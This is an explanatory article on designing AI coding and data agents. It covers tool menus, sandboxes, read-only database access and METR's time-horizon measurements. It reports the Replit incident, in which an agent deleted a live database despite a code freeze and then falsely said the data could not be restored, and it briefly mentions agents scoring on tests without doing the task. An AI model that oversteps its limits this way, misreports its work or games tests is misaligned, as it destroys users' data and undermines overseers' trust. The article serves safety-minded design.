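| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| Searching and reading files | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

A database can count matching records with one short query. With Bash, the agent has to work out how the files are organized and write a small program to go through them. The model wrote sophisticated commands, but they often didn't lead to the right answer.

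The test was also unfair to Bash at first. Some commands ran out of time because the software had to check 68,000 files, and the agent didn't know how the data was structured. Five questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. The gap narrowed considerably after the two companies fixed these problems.

An agent with both Bash and SQL was the most reliable. It often ran a query and then checked the answer against the files, and it consistently reached 100% accuracy, while the agent with only SQL occasionally made mistakes. The checking roughly doubled token use compared with SQL alone.

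These results conflict with d0 less than they seem to, because Vercel had kept d0's SQL tool. Bash replaced the tools that had helped the model understand the data, so the agent used it to read documentation, but it still used SQL to get the numbers. The lesson for designers is to keep a specialized tool when it does work the model would otherwise have to do itself, such as counting rows in a database.

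### A short menu with a large action space

Vercel cut d0's list of tools from 17 to two, but the agent could then do far more. A tool for searching a database's structure can only search, while Bash can also delete every file that the agent has permission to delete, download programs and send data to other computers.

The length of the menu affects how easily a model finds the right action, as the experiments with tool lists showed. The agent's permissions determine how much harm a wrong action can do. A designer can change either one without changing the other:

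| What the agent has | Tools on the menu | A serious mistake could |
|---|---|---|
| Bash on a developer's computer, with the password to a live database | 1 | destroy the live data |
| Bash in an isolated copy of the project | 1 | ruin the copy |
| Many special tools, one of which can change live data | many | overwrite the live data |
| Bash in isolation, plus SQL with read-only access | 2 | give somebody a wrong figure |

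Removing a tool doesn't prevent an action if a general tool can do the same thing. An agent without a `delete_file` tool can still delete files with the Bash command `rm`. If the designer blocks `rm`, the agent can use `find`, which has an option to delete files, or write a short Python program. A list of forbidden commands is therefore a weak safeguard. A limit set in the operating system or the database is better because it applies however the agent words the command.

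### Sandboxes and read-only access

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. For a programming task, it might work like this:

1. Software copies the project into the sandbox but leaves out the passwords to live systems.
2. The agent edits the copy and runs tests, with any commands it likes.
3. The software extracts the lines that the agent changed.
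4. A developer reviews the changes and applies them to the real project, and the software deletes the sandbox.

If the agent deletes every file in step 2, the developer loses a few minutes. The agent can still write and test almost any ordinary program in the sandbox. The sandbox is less suitable for faults that occur only on the live system. It also doesn't stop the agent from writing bad code that the developer accepts, or from sending the project's code elsewhere if the sandbox has an open internet connection.

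A simple agent is easier to put in a sandbox. Mini-SWE-agent runs each command as a separate process, so a developer can move the commands into a sandbox by changing one function call. The sandbox only needs to have Bash installed.

A database can enforce a different limit if the agent's account can read data but not change it. Vercel gives d0 this kind of access to its data. The agent then can't delete a record, either by mistake or because somebody has tricked it. It can still misread a question and report the wrong revenue, or show confidential data to the wrong employee.

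ZenML's *Building and Operating Production AI Agents at Scale* describes how d0 chooses how much data to use based on the user's permissions, to prevent unauthorized access. This is a hard limit only if ordinary software, not the language model, applies the permissions.

### The Replit deletion

An agent that has to change a database can't work with read-only access. Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs applications for users, had this problem in July 2025, when the agent deleted a live database despite a *code freeze*, an instruction to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had declared the freeze during a 12-day experiment with the service.

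According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote afterward that "I violated explicit instructions" and that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause. The freeze was only an instruction, so it worked no better than a warning the agent could dismiss.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was using one database for previews, testing and the live application. As a result, a command that would have been harmless in a test destroyed real records.

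The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Someone who believed the agent might have given up, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The application was a demonstration but contained real data, and heise online reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV and Fortune report the changes that he announced:

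- Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, so that the same mistake would destroy only test data.
- It would improve its system for restoring earlier versions. Users could already restore a backup with one click, without relying on the agent's opinion of whether this was possible.
- It would add a planning mode, in which users could discuss changes while the agent was unable to make any.

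To keep the databases apart, Replit now gives the variable `DATABASE_URL` a different value in each environment. It holds the address of the development database in the agent's sessions and of the live database in the published application.

A test database is useful only if it resembles the live one. It may contain a few sample records where the live one has millions, so a change that works in testing can be slow or fail after publication. Since December 2025, Replit has also run test and live databases on different infrastructure. If a customer's live record is wrong, someone has to correct it outside the agent's usual sessions.

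A more careful agent would have obeyed the freeze, and such agents have probably become more common since. But a year later Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, destroyed the live database in Antipov's account after confusing it with a test system. Two incidents don't show how often this happens. People also give agents far more work now, so accidents could increase even as each agent becomes safer.

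### How fast agents are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work by itself.

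*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models' horizons at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about 10 in a year, compared with about 3.3 when it doubles every seven months.

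The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

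These figures also depend partly on the software around the model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says its staff try each model on a small set of tasks, choose suitable agent software for it, and fix failures caused by the set-up. This work would be unnecessary if models could always show their full ability with a plain command line.

Progress is harder to measure in work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original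 set.

Capable agents may also find ways around limits, which is one reason METR's staff look for test runs where the agent scored without properly doing the task.

Designers can use results like these to decide when to remove an interface. If a new model solves as many tasks without the special editor, they can remove the editor. The same test is much less useful for deciding whether to remove a sandbox. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately. Destructive errors may be much rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose an agent destroys a live database once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would miss this error about 95% of the time, but a company that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a day would lose a database about every ten days.
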